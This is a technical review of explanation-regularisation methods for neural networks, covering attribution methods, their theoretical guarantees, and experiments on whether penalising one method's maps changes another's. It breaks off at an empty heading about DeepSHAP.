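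Hesse and colleagues measured training time and memory use at a larger scale, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with two images per batch. A step took 1.12 seconds with 32 EG baselines and 0.0086 seconds with gradient × input on the bias-free version, a ratio of about 130. EG used 14.57 GB of memory and gradient × input used 4.21 GB. Based on the number of gradients alone, one would expect a time ratio nearer 32, so developers should time their own network before relying on the larger figure. The comparison also assumes that a large image network needs as many baselines as a small survival model, which neither paper tested.

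### Grad-CAM and the sanity checks

In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) argue against any use of input gradients in training. Their method trains two image classifiers together. One predicts the label, such as the breed of a dog, and the other predicts a confounder, such as the background. A penalty on similarity between their Grad-CAM heatmaps pushes the first classifier to rely on different parts of the image from the second.

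Grad-CAM takes the activation maps Aₖ of a late convolutional layer and weights each by αₖ, the average gradient of the class logit with respect to that map:

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ )

Medina and colleagues treat the weights αₖ as constants during training, which avoids the second backward pass. An epoch still took about twice as long as ordinary training, as expected with two networks to train. On the hardest version of a benchmark with dogs on shifting backgrounds, their method's accuracy for the worst-off group was 66.3%, compared with 55.4% for the best competing method on that measure. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations of about 9 points, and their method's accuracy was only 38.0% when heatmap similarity was measured another way. None of the competing methods penalized input gradients, so the experiments don't show that Grad-CAM is a better choice than input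 gradients.

Medina and colleagues write that many input-gradient methods, in which they include IG and SHAP, hardly respond to a network's parameters and act like edge detectors. They cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. The second compared maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If a method's maps stay the same in these tests, they can't be showing what the network has learned.

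Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. IG and gradient × input had mixed results. Their maps still looked like the input image, and the ranking by absolute score stayed similar, but the correlation of the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. SHAP was not tested. The 2018 results therefore support using Grad-CAM but give no reason to prefer it to plain gradients.

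A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. IG and gradient × input multiply by the input, so two networks that look at the same image can have similar absolute maps even if they rely on different things. This would be a problem for a penalty on the overlap between two networks' maps, but much less so for a penalty on marked features in one network, because the input factor is fixed and training can only change the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues also show that plain gradients can trace edges in a very simple convolutional network, so Medina and colleagues' worry has some basis for images.

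### Which option suits which job

If the requirement concerns small changes, for instance that slightly brightening a pixel shouldn't affect the diagnosis, the plain gradient measures the right quantity with the least computation. It also works as a first attempt at removing a known shortcut, if the developer can test the model with the shortcut scrambled. It is a poor choice when the model may have saturated on the unwanted feature.

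Requirements about contributions, such as a limit on how much a postcode adds to a credit score, call for EG or IG. EG suits cases where no single baseline is natural, while IG is reasonable when one baseline has a clear meaning and the model is small. For EG, using 32 or more baselines is practical with a small network and tabular data. With a large image network, it makes sense to start with one baseline (k = 1) and raise k until the results on held-out data stop changing, retuning λ along the way. A developer whose model is already trained can add the penalty for a few final epochs. Liu and Avci tried this and reached an AUC of 0.925 on their artificial sentences, compared with 0.952 when they trained with the penalty from the start.

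Removing the biases is the best trade-off for someone about to train a ReLU network from scratch, if zero is a sensible baseline. It lowers accuracy slightly, but the developer can then compute exact IG maps with a single gradient. It doesn't suit language models with attention layers. It also doesn't suit unwanted features that are often zero, such as a black mark on an image, because the penalty would miss them.

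Grad-CAM suits convolutional image models when the unwanted cue occupies its own region, as a background does. Medina and colleagues' method needs a confounder label for each image, but no hand-drawn outline of the region. It compared less well with its competitors on portraits, where the label was hair colour and the confounder was gender, because the heatmaps for the two could be expected to overlap.

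## When satisfying one method guarantees satisfying another

An explanation loss acts directly only on the maps of the attribution method used in training. Whether other methods' maps must also change can partly be worked out by logic, without training a model. The easiest case is the requirement that a feature must not matter, which every method expresses as a score of zero. Other methods can still give the feature a large score if the training method's score is zero only at the data points, but not if the gradient with respect to that feature is also zero between them.

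### Zero at the data points

The one-feature model f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π) has derivative 1 − cos(2πx), which is zero at every whole number and positive everywhere else. If all the data are whole numbers, a penalty on the plain gradient is exactly zero and doesn't change the model. Yet the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 3, so IG between those points gives the feature a score of 3.

A zero IG score doesn't guarantee a zero gradient either. For f(x) = x(1 − x) with a baseline of 0, IG at x = 1 is zero because the output rises over the first half of the path and falls by the same amount over the second half. The gradient at x = 1 is −1.

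*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises the second example. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and scores the features of an additive model separately, which includes IG, EG and SHAP. For any score and any way the output might respond to the feature near the input, some model has that score and that response. The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside that neighbourhood and the class of models to be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks are. A zero score is therefore compatible with an output that rises steeply, falls steeply or stays flat near the input. The plain gradient does determine the response, but only in a small enough neighbourhood.

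Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinarily trained networks on eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the maps could be used to predict which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP did little better than random guessing. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

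### Zero throughout a region

If the derivative with respect to feature i is zero everywhere in a region, any path method whose paths stay inside that region gives the feature a score of zero, because it only adds up zeros. SmoothGrad does too if its noisy inputs stay inside the region.

For IG with a fixed baseline, the converse also holds. Suppose a feature's IG score is zero at every input in a region that contains the whole line from the baseline to each input. Moving an input slightly further along its line changes the score only through the gradient at the end of the line. Since the score stays at zero, the gradient with respect to that feature must be zero wherever it is continuous and the feature differs from its baseline value. In the x(1 − x) example, the IG score is 0 at x = 1 but 0.25 at x = 0.5, so checking at 0.5 would have revealed the feature's effect.

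The region has to contain the paths of both the training method and the checking method. For example, let f = (x₁ − x₂)² · x₁, with data points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both derivatives are zero everywhere on the straight line between the two points, so IG gives (0, 0). The Shapley value switches one feature at a time, so it also uses the model's output at (1, 0), which is 1, and gives (0.5, −0.5).

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, show the staircase problem in a trained network. They fitted a three-layer network to labelled points in a plane and used Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty to make it ignore the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical close to the training points, as intended, but it curved elsewhere, so the vertical coordinate still affected the predicted class. Adding a strong penalty on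 the size of the weights straightened the boundary. They also prove that in Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions, the output still depends on a feature after its gradient is set to zero at every training point. This dependence becomes small only if the functions are assumed to vary very slowly.

Their alternative is to require correct predictions throughout a region. During training, the program changes the marked features by up to a set amount and penalises any resulting errors. One version computes limits on the output across all the allowed changes, and on the toy data it gave a nearly vertical boundary without a weight penalty. Adding random noise to the marked features is simpler but can fail when there are many of them. In one of their linear examples, every irrelevant feature equals the correct answer and the single relevant feature is a noisy copy of it, so the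 model can average away the added noise across the irrelevant features. With 90 irrelevant features and a variance of 0.1 in the relevant one, the relevant feature gets only 10% of the weight. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining region training with the gradient penalty.

If the derivative never exceeds c in size along the path, the IG score can't exceed c · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| in size, so keeping the gradient small along the path also keeps the IG score small. But a small IG score doesn't guarantee a small gradient. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding ε · sin(mx) to a function changes its value by at most ε but its derivative by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the IG score in a one-feature model changes by at most 0.002, while the gradient can change by 10.

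### What EG training enforces

EG training estimates each score from random samples, and this makes the penalty stricter than a penalty on the exact map. Let s be one sample for feature i, which is the derivative at a random point x′ + α(x − x′) multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Its mean is EGᵢ(x). A training step averages k samples into s̄ and, in the simplest case, penalises s̄². The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, and averaging k independent samples divides the variance by k. The expected penalty is therefore

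E[s̄²] = EGᵢ(x)² + Var(s)/k

Neither term can be negative, so the penalty is zero only if both terms are zero. Every sample must then be zero, except in cases with probability zero. For a typical baseline that differs from x in feature i, the gradient must be zero almost everywhere on the line between x and the baseline. An EG score of zero requires only that the samples average to zero.

This holds for any finite k, but the variance counts for less as k grows. It has full weight at k = 1, a weight of 1/32 at k = 32, and none in a penalty on the exact map. With k = 1, the formula becomes

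E[s²] = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² · (∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ)² ]

This penalizes the squared plain gradient, as Ross and colleagues' method does, but at random points between the data points instead of at the data points themselves. It weights each squared gradient by the squared difference in the feature.

The one-sample penalty has a positive expected value in both of the earlier examples. For the staircase function at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, the expected penalty is 13.5, of which 9 is the squared score and 4.5 is variance. For x(1 − x) with the data points 0 and 1, the exact EG score is zero at both points, so a penalty on the exact map would leave the hump unchanged. The one-sample penalty averages 1/6 at each point, so training on it would flatten the hump.

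Using more samples per step makes the maps more accurate but weakens this guarantee. When the requirement is that a feature must not matter, using one baseline per step therefore gives a stronger guarantee and takes less compute. In a sparsity penalty, however, the noise from using one baseline can do harm by making irrelevant features look important.

If the one-sample penalty is exactly zero for all data points, the effect carries over to any path method that uses the same lines. If the data fill a region without gaps, the lines between data points cover the region, so the effect extends to all paths inside it. The effect also extends to the plain gradient at an input if the gradient is continuous there. A gradient that is zero almost everywhere along a line could still be nonzero at a single point, such as the input at the line's end, but continuity rules this out. This condition holds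 for smooth networks, and at almost every input for ReLU networks, whose gradient is constant within each piece.

The penalty is always zero for a feature that never varies in the data, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is always zero. For a rare feature, it is zero on most pairs. If a hospital tag appears in 1% of X-rays, only about 2% of random pairs differ in it.

Real training never brings the penalty to zero, because the task loss pulls against it and training samples only a limited number of points. A small penalty still limits the EG score, since EGᵢ(x)² can't exceed E[s²]. Its limit on the plain gradient is much looser. Suppose the input and baseline differ only in feature i, by a distance D, and the derivative changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the gradient at the input has size g, it is still at least g − Lr in size at a distance r from the input. Adding up the squares gives, as long as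 g is no larger than LD,

E[s²] ≥ D · g³/(3L)

The largest gradient the penalty allows is proportional to the cube root of the penalty, so cutting the penalty to an eighth only halves that gradient. In a ReLU network the gradient can jump, so L may be infinite, in which case the penalty doesn't limit the gradient. Only experiments can show how well the effect transfers after ordinary, incomplete training.

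### Requirements other than zero

Zero stays zero when multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, but any other value changes. The table assumes that the plain gradient meets a requirement at every point in a region containing the path from the baseline to the input.

| Plain gradient throughout the region | IG along a path in the region |
|---|---|
| Zero for feature i | Score of zero |
| At most c in size | Score of at most c · \|xᵢ − x′ᵢ\| in size |
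| Never negative | Positive or zero if xᵢ is above the baseline, negative or zero if below |
| Equal for two neighbouring pixels | Scores in proportion to the pixels' distances from the baseline |
| Positive, and larger for x₁ than for x₂ | Higher score for x₁ if it has risen from the baseline at least as far as x₂ |

The sign row is useful when, for example, a higher income must never lower a credit score. If the model's gradient with respect to income is never negative, IG gives income a negative attribution only when the applicant earns less than the baseline.

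Smoothness does not reliably carry over from gradient maps to EG maps. If a linear model gives two neighbouring pixels equal weights, its gradient map is perfectly smooth across them. The EG score of each pixel, however, is its weight times its distance from its mean. If the first pixel is 2 above its mean in one image and the second is 1 below, their EG scores are equal only when 2w₁ = −w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the pixels' weights. If both pixels are 1 above their means in another image, their scores are equal only when w₁ = w₂. Only weights of zero satisfy both equations, so a linear model that uses either pixel can't have a perfectly smooth EG map for both images.

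Sparsity carries over when it consists of exact zeros throughout a region, but degrees of sparsity depend on the scale of the features. For example, if a linear model has gradients of (10, 1), and the first feature lies 0.1 from its mean on average while the second lies 1 from its mean, their average absolute EG scores are equal. Rescaling every feature to have the same average distance from its mean removes this mismatch between gradients and EG scores for linear models. It does so only for averages over the data, because one person's features still lie at different distances from their means.

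A ranking that must hold for every input can be achievable under one method and impossible under another. Suppose x₁ must always outrank x₂ in absolute score in a linear model. The plain gradient satisfies this whenever |w₁| > |w₂|. Expected gradients (EG) gives x₁ a score of zero for any input where x₁ equals its mean, so x₂ outranks it there unless x₂ also equals its mean or has zero weight.

These differences affect how to interpret the comparisons by Erion and colleagues, who applied the same smoothness, graph and sparsity penalties to EG and to plain gradients. Each penalty had the same formula for both methods but constrained the model differently. EG may have produced better results because its constraints suited those tasks, rather than because it measured the same property more accurately.

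### What the predictions leave open

An explanation loss can also succeed without changing what the model relies on, because the predictions don't fully determine the maps.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss unchanged. Suppose a two-class model has the logits x₁ and −x₁, and a developer penalises the first logit's dependence on x₁. Subtracting x₁ from both logits gives 0 and −2x₁. Plain gradients, IG and EG now all give x₁ a score of zero for the first logit at every input, so the result transfers fully between methods. But the model makes the same predictions as before and still relies only on x₁. Penalising the difference between the logits prevents this, as does penalising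 log-probabilities, as Ross and colleagues did.

Gradients can also change a lot while accuracy changes only modestly. Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They deliberately trained one version to have worse gradients, and it had the noisiest gradient maps of the four. It classified 74.87% of the test images correctly, compared with 78.01% for the ordinary network.

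Class labels determine even less about a model's gradients than probabilities do. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two models can give every input the same label and have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. The proof takes any two-class model and any other function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. It adds a constant to g to make it positive where the model predicts the positive class, and subtracts a constant to make it negative where the model predicts the negative class. Constants don't affect gradients, so the new model has the gradients of g except in a strip along the boundary between the classes, where the output is scaled down to pass continuously through zero. This strip can be made as thin as one likes.

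If g is constant, the new model's gradient is zero outside the strip, so a plain-gradient penalty is zero on all data there, even if the labels depend entirely on a forbidden feature. IG detects the dependence when the baseline lies on the other side of the boundary from the input. One-sample EG training also penalises it, but its samples may rarely land in the strip. Suppose a one-feature model's output changes by 1 within a strip that takes up a thousandth of the line between baseline and input. On average, one sample in a thousand lands in the strip and gives an attribution of 1,000, and the rest give 0. The expected squared penalty is 1,000, but the sampled penalty is zero on most training steps.

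Black and colleagues also found large differences between real networks. On the German Credit data, networks that differed only in their random seed or in a single training example had similar accuracy, but shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features, as ranked by plain gradient. Two random top-five lists from the 61 encoded columns would share about 0.4 features, so the agreement was better than chance but still low. Averaging over an ensemble of networks improved agreement.

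Some of this freedom comes from directions in which the data never vary. If x₁ always equals x₂ in the data, the models x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ make the same predictions on it. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, their IG maps are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Completeness requires only that the attributions sum to 1. A penalty on x₁ can therefore move all the weight to x₂ without changing any predictions on the data. This is useful if the two features will differ after deployment and the model should rely on x₂.

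Images have many such directions, because realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated digits that lie on a known 10-dimensional surface among 1,024 pixel dimensions. They measured the length of the gradient's component along the surface as a fraction of the gradient's total length. This fraction averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, raised the average to 0.68. The paper also proves that good predictions don't guarantee this alignment, by constructing a problem on which a classifier with no test errors has gradients perpendicular to the data's surface for nearly half of the inputs.

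DNA sequences are a case in which one can calculate the undetermined part exactly. Models usually receive each position as four columns, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The columns always sum to 1, so adding c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to the output changes no prediction, for any c. It adds c to all four gradients at that position. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component by subtracting the average of the four gradients from each of them:

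corrected gradient = gradient − average over the four letters

Subtracting the mean turns both (3, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) into (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The trained networks often had a large undetermined component. At about 20 to 40% of positions, the gradient pointed more than 30 degrees away from the directions in which real sequences can vary. On artificial sequences with planted patterns, the correction brought the maps of plain gradients, SmoothGrad, IG and EG closer to the truth.

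Without the correction, a penalty on a single column has a loophole like the one for logits. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1, −1) belong to models with identical predictions, but only the second satisfies a requirement that the first column score zero. Summing the four EG scores at a position also removes the undetermined component if the baselines are real sequences, because the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ then sum to zero. This cancellation fails for IG from an all-zero baseline, because an input of zeros isn't a possible sequence.

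### From training inputs to new ones

Developers can apply an explanation loss only to a limited number of inputs. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove when a requirement that holds on those inputs also holds on new ones. They measure each violation by a loss, which is zero when the model meets the requirement at that input and here is at most 1. If the model meets the requirement on k random inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ

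average violation on new inputs ≤ 2Rₖ + √(ln(4/δ)/(2k))

The second term is 0.047 for 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence. Rₖ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the violations of some model in the class could match random signs on k inputs. It is small for simple models. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so one input is enough to determine it. For a large network, Rₖ can be so high that the bound is useless.

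The requirement also has to follow some rule across inputs. If the features a person marks on one image have no relation to those marked on another, meeting the requirement on the first gives no reason to expect that the model will meet it on the second. Pukdee and colleagues note that simpler rules require fewer marked examples.

The researchers also trained two-layer networks to learn an unknown function from labelled examples and from its exact gradients at 20 inputs. Networks trained with a simple penalty on the gradient error matched the function's gradients less closely on new inputs than networks trained with the researchers' own method, which alternates between two models. One model learns to match the known gradients while staying close to the other's predictions on 1,000 unlabelled inputs. The other then learns from the labels and the first model's predictions.

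The bound covers only the attribution method in the requirement, and only new inputs from the same source. If all data are whole numbers, the staircase function has a zero gradient on every new input, but its IG score from 0 to 3 is 3, so a developer who wants a guarantee for IG has to compute IG. On fresh inputs, the complexity term disappears because the model was not fitted to them. If none of 1,000 fresh inputs violates a yes-or-no requirement under IG, the true rate of violations is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

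## Experiments that train with one method and check with others

Penalizing one method's maps guarantees something about another method's maps only under strict conditions that ordinary training rarely meets, so experiments have to measure how much of the effect transfers. The basic experiment trains one model with an explanation loss and one without it, then compares their maps using at least one method that the loss did not use. Few published studies have done this, and most of those used small models.

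### Training a classifier to use marked words

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran the most thorough version. They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each of the 6,920 training sentences came with marks on the words that justify its label, which a heuristic derived from human ratings. The explanation loss was the average absolute difference between the model's map and these marks. They used three training methods:

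- *Top-layer attention.* In each layer of a transformer, every position takes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, and the weights are called attention. The classifier reads its answer from one special position, so the map consists of that position's weights in the last layer.
- *Attention rollout.* This combines the attention of all layers. It replaces each layer's attention matrix A with 0.5·A + 0.5·I, because every position also passes on its own vector, and multiplies the resulting matrices.
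- *Gradient × input.*

They checked every model with all three methods, and also with ALTI and two versions of DecompX, which split the vectors inside the network into contributions from each word and follow these contributions through the layers. One version of DecompX includes the final classification step. Of the six methods, only gradient × input is gradient-based.

Each method's score is an AUC, which is the percent chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. Random maps would score 50.

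In the joint set-up, training minimises the usual sum of the classification loss and λ times the explanation loss. Ferreira and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.6 and 1.4 and kept the one with the lowest classification loss. In the constrained set-up, the explanation loss becomes a requirement:

minimise the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They first trained models on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go, then set the limit b close to that value. During training, the program adjusts the weight of the explanation loss to enforce this limit. The table gives averages over 15 seeds on held-out sentences from the same source.

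| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
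| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Joint training on attention raised the attention score from 35.6 to 78.6 but left four of the other five scores almost unchanged. The fifth, ALTI, rose by 5.5 points. Ferreira and colleagues call this exception small, but the gain is more than five times its standard error over 15 seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who looked only at attention would have concluded that the model had learned to use the marked words.

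They also compared each method's maps before and after training, using the difference between the maps of two ordinary models with different seeds as a baseline. For methods not used in the loss, the maps of attention-trained and ordinary models mostly differed by no more than this baseline.

Joint training on rollout or gradient × input hardly changed any map, including the maps in the loss, so these rows provide little evidence about transfer. The maps hardly changed because the explanation loss was enforced too weakly. With rollout, it ended at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that training on that loss alone could reach. When Ferreira and colleagues raised its weight λ as far as 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum, but the classification loss rose. Any test of transfer should first confirm that the training method's own maps have changed.

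The constrained set-up forced that change, and training on rollout or gradient × input then raised all six scores. Constrained training on attention still changed only the attention and ALTI scores.

### What the constraint cost

Constrained training on rollout lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 94.4 to 91.1 on test sentences from the same source, and from 91.0 to 89.6 on Movies, a set of much longer film reviews. With gradient × input, F1 on Movies fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds. Only about one in three of these runs reduced both losses, so Ferreira and colleagues trained extra models until they had 15 that did. The gradient × input row above therefore covers only the successful runs.

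Joint training on attention instead raised F1 on Movies slightly, to 93.1, mainly because fewer runs turned out badly. The models that improved showed little sign outside the attention map of relying more on the marked words, and the models that did show it became less accurate. These results don't fit the explanation in earlier work, which credited such gains to greater reliance on the marked words.

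### The transfer ratio

The raw gains are hard to compare, because some methods start lower and have more room to rise. A transfer ratio divides the gain under a checking method B by the gain that training on B itself would have brought:

transfer ratio (A → B) = (B's score after training on A − B's score without explanation loss) / (B's score after training on B − B's score without explanation loss)

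A ratio of 1 means training on A improved B's maps as much as training on B directly, and 0 means it had no effect on them. For rollout → gradient × input, the ratio in the constrained rows is (67.6 − 50.7)/(81.5 − 50.7) = 16.9/30.8 = 0.55. Ferreira and colleagues published the same scores for 50 Yelp reviews that none of the models had trained on, so the ratios can be calculated there too.

| Trained on → checked with | Film review sentences | Yelp reviews |
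|---|---|---|
| Attention → rollout | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention → gradient × input | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Rollout → attention | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Rollout → gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Gradient × input → attention | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gradient × input → rollout | 0.25 | 0.41 |

In both columns, training on attention brings no gain under the other two methods, while training on either of those brings a third to two thirds of the possible gain under attention.

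The asymmetry between rollout and gradient × input is less convincing. On the film sentences the ratios are 0.55 and 0.25, but the raw gains are almost the same, at 16.9 and 15.0 points. The ratios differ because direct training raised the rollout score by 61.2 points and the gradient × input score by only 30.8. On the Yelp reviews the difference disappears. Rollout training did bring larger gains under ALTI and DecompX, neither of which was used for training. However, ALTI combines its layers in a way that resembles rollout, and DecompX also builds on attention, so both are more similar to rollout than to gradient × input.

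The ratio has other weaknesses. It is meaningless when training on B barely improves B's score or lowers it. With joint training on rollout, the denominator would be 0.8 points, and on Movies, constrained attention training lowered the attention score from 70.0 to 68.8. The ratio also leaves out variation between seeds. The attention score after training on gradient × input had a standard deviation of 16 points, or 0.31 in the ratio. Finally, the ratio compares scores rather than maps, and two methods could both reach an AUC of 80 while ranking different marked words first.

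### Why training on one layer doesn't reach the others

According to Ferreira and colleagues, attention training failed because top-layer attention describes only one layer, so training can satisfy the loss in that layer alone.

For example, the marked word might be "brilliant" in the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is brilliant". By the last layer, the vector at the position of "brilliant" also contains information from the rest of the sentence, because the earlier layers have mixed the positions. The last layer can therefore put all its attention on that position, so that the map matches the marks perfectly, and still base the answer on "thin" or "plot".

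Rollout gives "brilliant" a high score only if attention leads back to that word through every layer. Gradient × input also depends on the whole network, since the derivative passes through all of it. Training therefore has to change what happens in the lower layers to satisfy either loss.

The scores for individual layers support this account. Attention training improved the match with the marks only in the top layer, while constrained rollout training improved it throughout the network. The experiment includes only one method that reads a single layer, so it can't show whether the decisive difference is depth or the kind of method.

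### Correcting an image model through one explainer or several

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) trained a small convolutional network on digits with a misleading grey square in one corner, like those Ross and colleagues used. XIL is explanatory interactive machine learning, in which a user corrects a model's explanations. They penalized attribution to the square, computed with plain gradients (as Ross and colleagues had done), Grad-CAM, or influence functions, which estimate how a change in the training data would change the model.

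To compute their score, they rescale the positive part of each map to between 0 and 1, then calculate the percentage of marked pixels above a threshold. Lower scores are better. The results are averages of five runs.

| Checked with | No penalty | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | Influence functions | Plain gradient and Grad-CAM | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
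| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 15.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| IG | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 37.7 | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| *Test accuracy (%)* | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

(In the paper, "IG" means plain input gradients, and Integrated Gradients appears as "IntGrad".)

Training on plain gradients lowered the IG score from 41.3 to 0.0, so the transfer was complete. A zero gradient at the data points doesn't guarantee a zero IG score. The data may have helped, because the squares come in different shades, so the penalty applies at several levels of brightness.

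Friedrich and colleagues take the remaining Grad-CAM and LIME scores as evidence that the corrected models still rely on the square, but the accuracy figures are evidence against this. The network trained on plain gradients got 98.8% of the test images right, the same share as a network that had never seen a misleading square. A network that still relied heavily on the square would make more mistakes on the test images, because the square's shade is random there.

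Another of their comparisons supports this reading. They trained a network without an explanation loss, using extra examples in which the misleading cue was corrected. It reached 98.9%, yet it scored 14.7 under Grad-CAM and 36.9 under LIME, slightly more than the network trained on plain gradients. Much of the remaining score may therefore come from the checking methods themselves. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse, so some of the attribution for a digit can spill into a corner. The paper doesn't give these scores for the network that never saw a square, which would show how low they can go.

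The reverse happened with a penalty that pushes Grad-CAM maps to cover the digit. Accuracy rose to 96.6%, but the Grad-CAM score for the square worsened from 38.7 to 46.8. On a harder dataset with pictures of clothes instead of digits, accuracy with the same penalty was 58.2%, the same as without any correction.

The clothes also show that a transfer ratio can depend on the data as much as on the two methods:

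| Trained on → checked with | Digits | Clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient → Grad-CAM | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM → plain gradient | 0.48 | 0.92 |

For a developer who wants the effect to spread to other methods, plain gradients look like the better choice on digits. Grad-CAM looks like the better choice on clothes, where it has the better ratio, but training with it gave a less accurate model (78.6%, compared with 89.4% for plain gradients).

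Summing several penalties worked well for the methods included in the sum. With plain gradients and Grad-CAM together, every score except LIME's was close to zero, and accuracy barely changed. Methods outside the sum benefited modestly. LIME's score fell from 32.1 with the plain gradient penalty alone to 27.9 with all three penalties. Each extra penalty also adds computation. This approach treats each method separately, unlike losses that reward agreement between methods.

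### Guiding image models with bounding boxes

Larger image models bring in another question, which is the layer at which to apply the penalty. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise objects in the photo collections PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, and used boxes around the objects as the marks. Their best-performing loss rewards a high share of positive attribution inside the box:

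share inside the box = positive scores inside the box / all positive scores

They paired each attribution method with a type of network. They used gradient × input with an ordinary ResNet-50, and IG with a version without biases, where Hesse and colleagues had shown that IG needs only one gradient. The third type, B-cos, is designed so that the network's own computation yields a contribution for each pixel.

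With the penalty on input-level maps, the B-cos network placed as much as 71.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes on PASCAL VOC, with an F1 score of 79.4. The best results for the other two were 62.3% for IG and 55.8% for gradient × input, both with F1 scores of about 69. Rao and colleagues scored each network with its own method, so these figures don't measure transfer or separate the method's effect from the architecture's.

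The choice of method hardly mattered at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM gave nearly the same results as gradient × input on the ordinary network and as IG on the bias-free one. This is because a ResNet-50 only averages over positions and applies a weighted sum after that layer, so the remaining function is linear apart from a constant. The methods then give the same map, except that Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero.

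In the finding closest to transfer, Rao and colleagues penalised B-cos maps at intermediate layers and then checked the maps at the input. Guidance at a middle layer improved the input-level maps about as much as guidance at the input did, and training ran 1.7 times as fast. One likely reason this worked when top-layer attention failed is that a convolutional layer combines information mainly from neighbouring positions, so a location deep in the network still corresponds roughly to a region of the image. A transformer's attention layers can move information between any two words.

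Rao and colleagues also tested whether guidance changes the models' predictions, using the Waterbirds-100 dataset. In the training images, water birds always appear over water and land birds over land, but half the birds in the test images are on the wrong background. They used boxes for only 1% of the training images. The table shows accuracy on water birds over land, which they treat as the worst-off group.

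| Network and method | No guidance | Guided at the input | Guided at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 43.4% | 56.1% | 53.1% |
| Without biases, IG | 38.6% | 49.2% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, gradient × input | 53.7% | 47.9% | 60.7% |

The paper's main result for this dataset, the improvement from 43.4% to 56.1%, comes from the B-cos network. On the ordinary network, applying the same loss to input-level gradient × input lowered accuracy on the worst-off group from 53.7% to 47.9%, while guidance at the last layer raised it. That fall is uncertain because the averages cover only four runs, or two for the unguided networks, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 5.5 points. Still, the results don't support the idea that guiding input-level maps always corrects the model.

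### Gradient training that improved DeepSHAP maps

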